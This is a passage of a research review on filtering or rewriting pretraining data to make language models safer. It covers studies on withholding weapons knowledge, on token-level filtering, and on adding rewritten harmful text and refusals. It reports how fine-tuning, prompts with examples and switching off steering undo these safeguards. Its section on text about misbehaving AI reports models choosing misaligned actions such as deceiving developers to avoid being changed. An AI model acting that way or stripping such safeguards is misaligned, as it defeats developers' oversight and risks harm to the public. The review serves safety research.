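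This evidence comes from classifiers and word lists built for a single purpose, so it is only indirect evidence about annotators that label many properties. A general safety label would also miss much of what a filter for dangerous knowledge has to find. For example, a virology paper written for other scientists would probably count as safe under propella-1's rubric, because it doesn't promote anything dangerous.

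### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while keeping ordinary science. They tried six ways of finding it:

- a small language model fine-tuned on harmful and harmless examples
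- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules on what counts as harmful
- a comparison of a text's perplexity under an ordinary model and under one fine-tuned on harmful documents, which should predict similar documents better
- the same comparison, with harmful documents placed in the second model's prompt instead
- a fastText classifier
- a list of the names of dangerous items, with each document scored by how densely they occur

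The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so it had language models write some. The harmless documents contained answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones contained answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. On these, the prompted large model had an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned small model had 0.94. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small one and tried combining it with other methods.

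The team then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, drawing the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. When the team added the prompted large model as a second step, the filter stopped working and WMDP scores rose slightly. This method had the best test score but failed on real documents, probably because they differ from the synthetic ones. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, so the team used only the small model.

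Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous text but also more useful science, and an overly aggressive filter harmed chemistry and biology most. Filtering at the team's chosen threshold reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

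The filter modestly reduced what the model learned. If a model has learned the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On this assumption, *k* fell from 11.6% to 7.7%. The unfiltered model had learned little of the material, and the filtered model had learned two thirds as much. The experiment supports the claim that a filter can target one subject with little damage to others, but it can't show how well the same filter would work on a model that had learned much more.

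### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a larger effect and tested how easily someone could reverse it. They were concerned about models with public weights, because anyone can download such a model, and fine-tuning it quickly removes most safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms, which a large model extracted from 24,453 documents on biological subjects that could help someone cause harm. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The second stage uses an encoder classifier to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

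The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They filtered the web text with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of documents. For the higher-quality text, they compared the list alone, which removed 9.4%, with the list followed by the classifier, which removed only 5.0% because the classifier kept nearly half of the documents the list had flagged.

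A model that knows no biology can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team saw no loss in their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

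To test resistance to tampering, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also failed to give them the removed knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

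Filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web can therefore look up what its developers withheld. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

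### Removing single tokens

These filters keep or drop whole documents, as a filter based on propella-1's labels would. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed only the tokens about an unwanted subject and kept the rest of the document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related subject to preserve.

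Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because a token's meaning depends on context. "Virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This labels a whole phrase about inserting a catheter, for example, rather than just the word "catheter". They then trained a 224-million-parameter annotator on these labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on web pages.

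A developer can use token labels for loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the input. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown, meaning how many times more training computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal but only about 30 with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend line, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation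 as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters, if training tokens rose in proportion to parameters.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on science and other subjects hardly changed, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. The researchers fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. Compared with models treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, those trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text and those trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering had a much larger advantage over other safeguards, so its apparent durability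 depends on the subject and on the method it is compared with.

### Undoing a filter for $80

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of restoring filtered knowledge. The study, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, used models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in hidden ones, much as an encoder learns to fill in hidden words. Developers often release such models openly, and some leave virus data out of the training set as a safeguard.

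The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Its broadest filter removed only 4.8% of the data. Filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap widened as the models grew. When tested on predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and it worked better on larger models, as in Rathi and Radford's study.

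But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, at a cost of $47 to $79. It required at most about 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the model's pretraining data. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the evidence for that is weak because only a few sizes were tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

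Fine-tuning can also restore part of the lost ability without the removed data. The team fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap, though an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed better.

Scale, an AI data company, reports that its researchers and their partners reached a similar conclusion about open biological models such as Evo 2 in a separate collaboration. They found that knowledge a filter was meant to exclude may persist in the model and that common techniques can recover it.

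These results contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues less than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that defeat most other safeguards, but the expense is trivial for anyone who already has the equipment and skill to fine-tune a model.

Getting the data may be the greater obstacle. Protein sequences are mostly public, and the $80 excludes finding and preparing them. Hazardous text can be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless substitutes for hazardous text. But if the dangerous documents are easy to find on the open web, an attacker can collect them with the same kind of classifier the developer used to remove them.

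When a model stays on its developer's servers, users can't freely fine-tune the weights and the developer can monitor what they ask, so filtering is one safeguard among several. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could also withhold dangerous knowledge from the model and let trusted scientists use a version connected to a restricted database.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Experiments on behaviour usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare removing harmful web pages with rewriting them. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a 600-billion-token corpus of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text.

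A large model scored 10,000 pages from 0 (safest) to 5. The team used these scores to train a small classifier, and also scored the pages with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which raises recall but also causes more false alarms.

The team rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the subject and its dangers. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racist violence to a child. It turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and is politely refused and told why. The team then turned those dialogues into educational articles about why such acts are wrong.

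After pretraining, every model received the same instruction training, including examples of refusals. Nearly all of them then refused harmful requests, whatever they had read in pretraining. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, a harmless step that many users of an open model might take:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
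| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral education also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues explain that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The increase of five points is small, though, and keeping only the safest pages also removes a lot of harmless writing about war, crime and illness. The increase could come from this loss as well as from the lack of harmful examples.

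The improvement from the added text is much larger, at nearly 24 points. Teaching a model how to handle harmful subjects can therefore work better than filtering them out of its training data. The model may not need the original harmful pages, since the best of these models were trained on rewritten versions of them.

The team reduced the rate further, to about 8%, with a warning tag. During pretraining, it inserted the tag at random positions in harmful text, in an amount equal to 5% of the text's length. When the finished model writes an answer, a program called SafeBeam develops several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. When the team introduced the tag only in later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The further reduction depends on SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without that program.

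O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from Maini and colleagues. A filtered version was not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and prompts containing several examples of bad answers could still make the filtered version misbehave.

### When to introduce harmful subjects

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, varied when the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education were introduced. The models first trained only on safe text, and this material was added immediately, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

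Before any instruction training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four with ordinary text generation. The safest models were first given the added material after 20% or 60% of training. After the team fine-tuned the models on maths problems, introducing it after about 20% of training worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing it from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

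The model trained only on safe text was also the only one of the four whose pretraining data included no refusals, which weakens this comparison as evidence against filtering. Its poor result could come from the lack of harmful subjects, the lack of refusals, or both. Training a model on safe text plus refusals to invented requests would help separate these explanations. All four models had similar average scores on general tests, between 35.6% and 37.2%, so the added material did not noticeably reduce the other three models' general abilities.

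### Adding toxic text to make toxicity removable

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text without rewriting it. This Harvard team started from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A model has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The team defined the entanglement of a concept *i* as

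*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If toxicity is highly entangled with, say, informal speech, a developer who suppresses toxicity will suppress informal speech too.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the most entangled concept has a value of at least

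√( (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) *M*) ).

In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, this minimum is 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was higher than the others'. Adding more examples of that group brought its entanglement down to about the same level as the others'. Filtering out toxic text might therefore leave the model with a more entangled representation of toxicity.

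To test this on real text, the team trained language models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive discussion. It kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. It trained two models for each mix, each on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan text generated more toxic text. But a simple classifier could also recognise toxicity from their internal activity slightly more accurately, by about one percentage point on average, and its accuracy became particularly high for some parts of the model.

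The team used those parts to steer the model, shifting the activity of 30 selected components away from the toxic direction as it wrote. With strong steering, models trained on C4 plus some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on C4 alone, but toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text passed a certain point. Models trained with toxic text also lost less of their general ability for a given reduction in toxicity.

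This result matters most to a developer who controls how people use the model. Someone who downloads the weights can turn the steering off, leaving a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. The models are also very small by current standards, and 4chan is an extreme choice of training data. Reports about abuse, court judgments and counterspeech might teach a model to recognise toxicity with less risk of teaching it to be toxic, but the experiment didn't test this.

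### Text about misbehaving AI

Pretraining data also contains stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might take its idea of the role from these texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each.

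One model was trained on unfiltered text. Another was trained on text filtered with a word list to remove discussion of AI, as well as negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. This affected 9.3% of the main pretraining documents, which were replaced with others from the corpus. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AI systems that behaved well.

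The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being changed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only situations like those in the article-based scenarios, so the textbook-based ones tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any instruction training:

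| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices, and adding good examples reduced them much further. The good examples also reduced misaligned choices in scenarios the documents had not covered, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

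The evidence that bad examples cause bad behaviour is weaker. Choosing randomly between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may mostly reflect indifference or confusion. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the result to 51%, also close to chance, and had no effect on the textbook scenarios.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same instruction and safety training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. The team suggests, in line with the Harvard study, that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

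Adding the good examples lowered average accuracy on seven general tests from 49% to 45%, with drops of 11 points on both an easy science test and PIQA. Adding them only in the last billion tokens of pretraining limited the average loss to two points. After instruction training, the model given them late chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time without a special prompt, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

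A model that picks the honest option from two written answers to a one-paragraph scenario might still deceive someone during a long task with real tools. The team trained only one model on each dataset. It also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Withholding facts and teaching refusal

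O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. A scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model trained without those documents has little from which to work out the fact. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text. Filtering then leaves the ability in place and removes examples that could have taught the model to recognise and avoid the behaviour.

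Rathi and Radford's experiment on refusals fits this explanation. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. It apparently only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic sentences often use words that also appear in harmless text.

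The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects, but they had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore have difficulty training a filtered model to discuss one part of a removed subject and refuse another.

Alignment Pretraining is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because removing discussion of AI improved behaviour. Its scenarios may test something different from refusal. A model has to recognise harm to refuse a harmful request, but it can draw on whatever it has read about AI to choose how an AI assistant would act. Reading fewer stories about treacherous machines may therefore make it less likely to choose treacherous actions. However, many of the documents about well-behaved AI described a system that considered a harmful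 action and rejected it. The best results in that study, as in Safety Pretraining, thus came from models that had read about bad behaviour in a context that made clear why it was wrong.

The explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these teams filtered one corpus for both purposes and compared the results. The studies differ in model size, training data, classifiers and attacks, any of which could account for some of the contrast. To test the explanation directly, a team would train four models on versions of the same corpus: one unfiltered, one without a dangerous subject, one without toxic text, and one without either. The team would then apply the same safety training and attacks to all four models.

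If the explanation is right, a developer needs labels that distinguish dangerous instructions from abusive language, because the instructions should be removed while some of the abuse may be worth keeping with added context. propella-1's single "harmful" value can't make that distinction, but separate labels for each kind of harm, like those of Mendu and colleagues, could. Neither scheme is likely to flag the virology paper, because that would require a label for hazardous knowledge that applies regardless of the author's intent.
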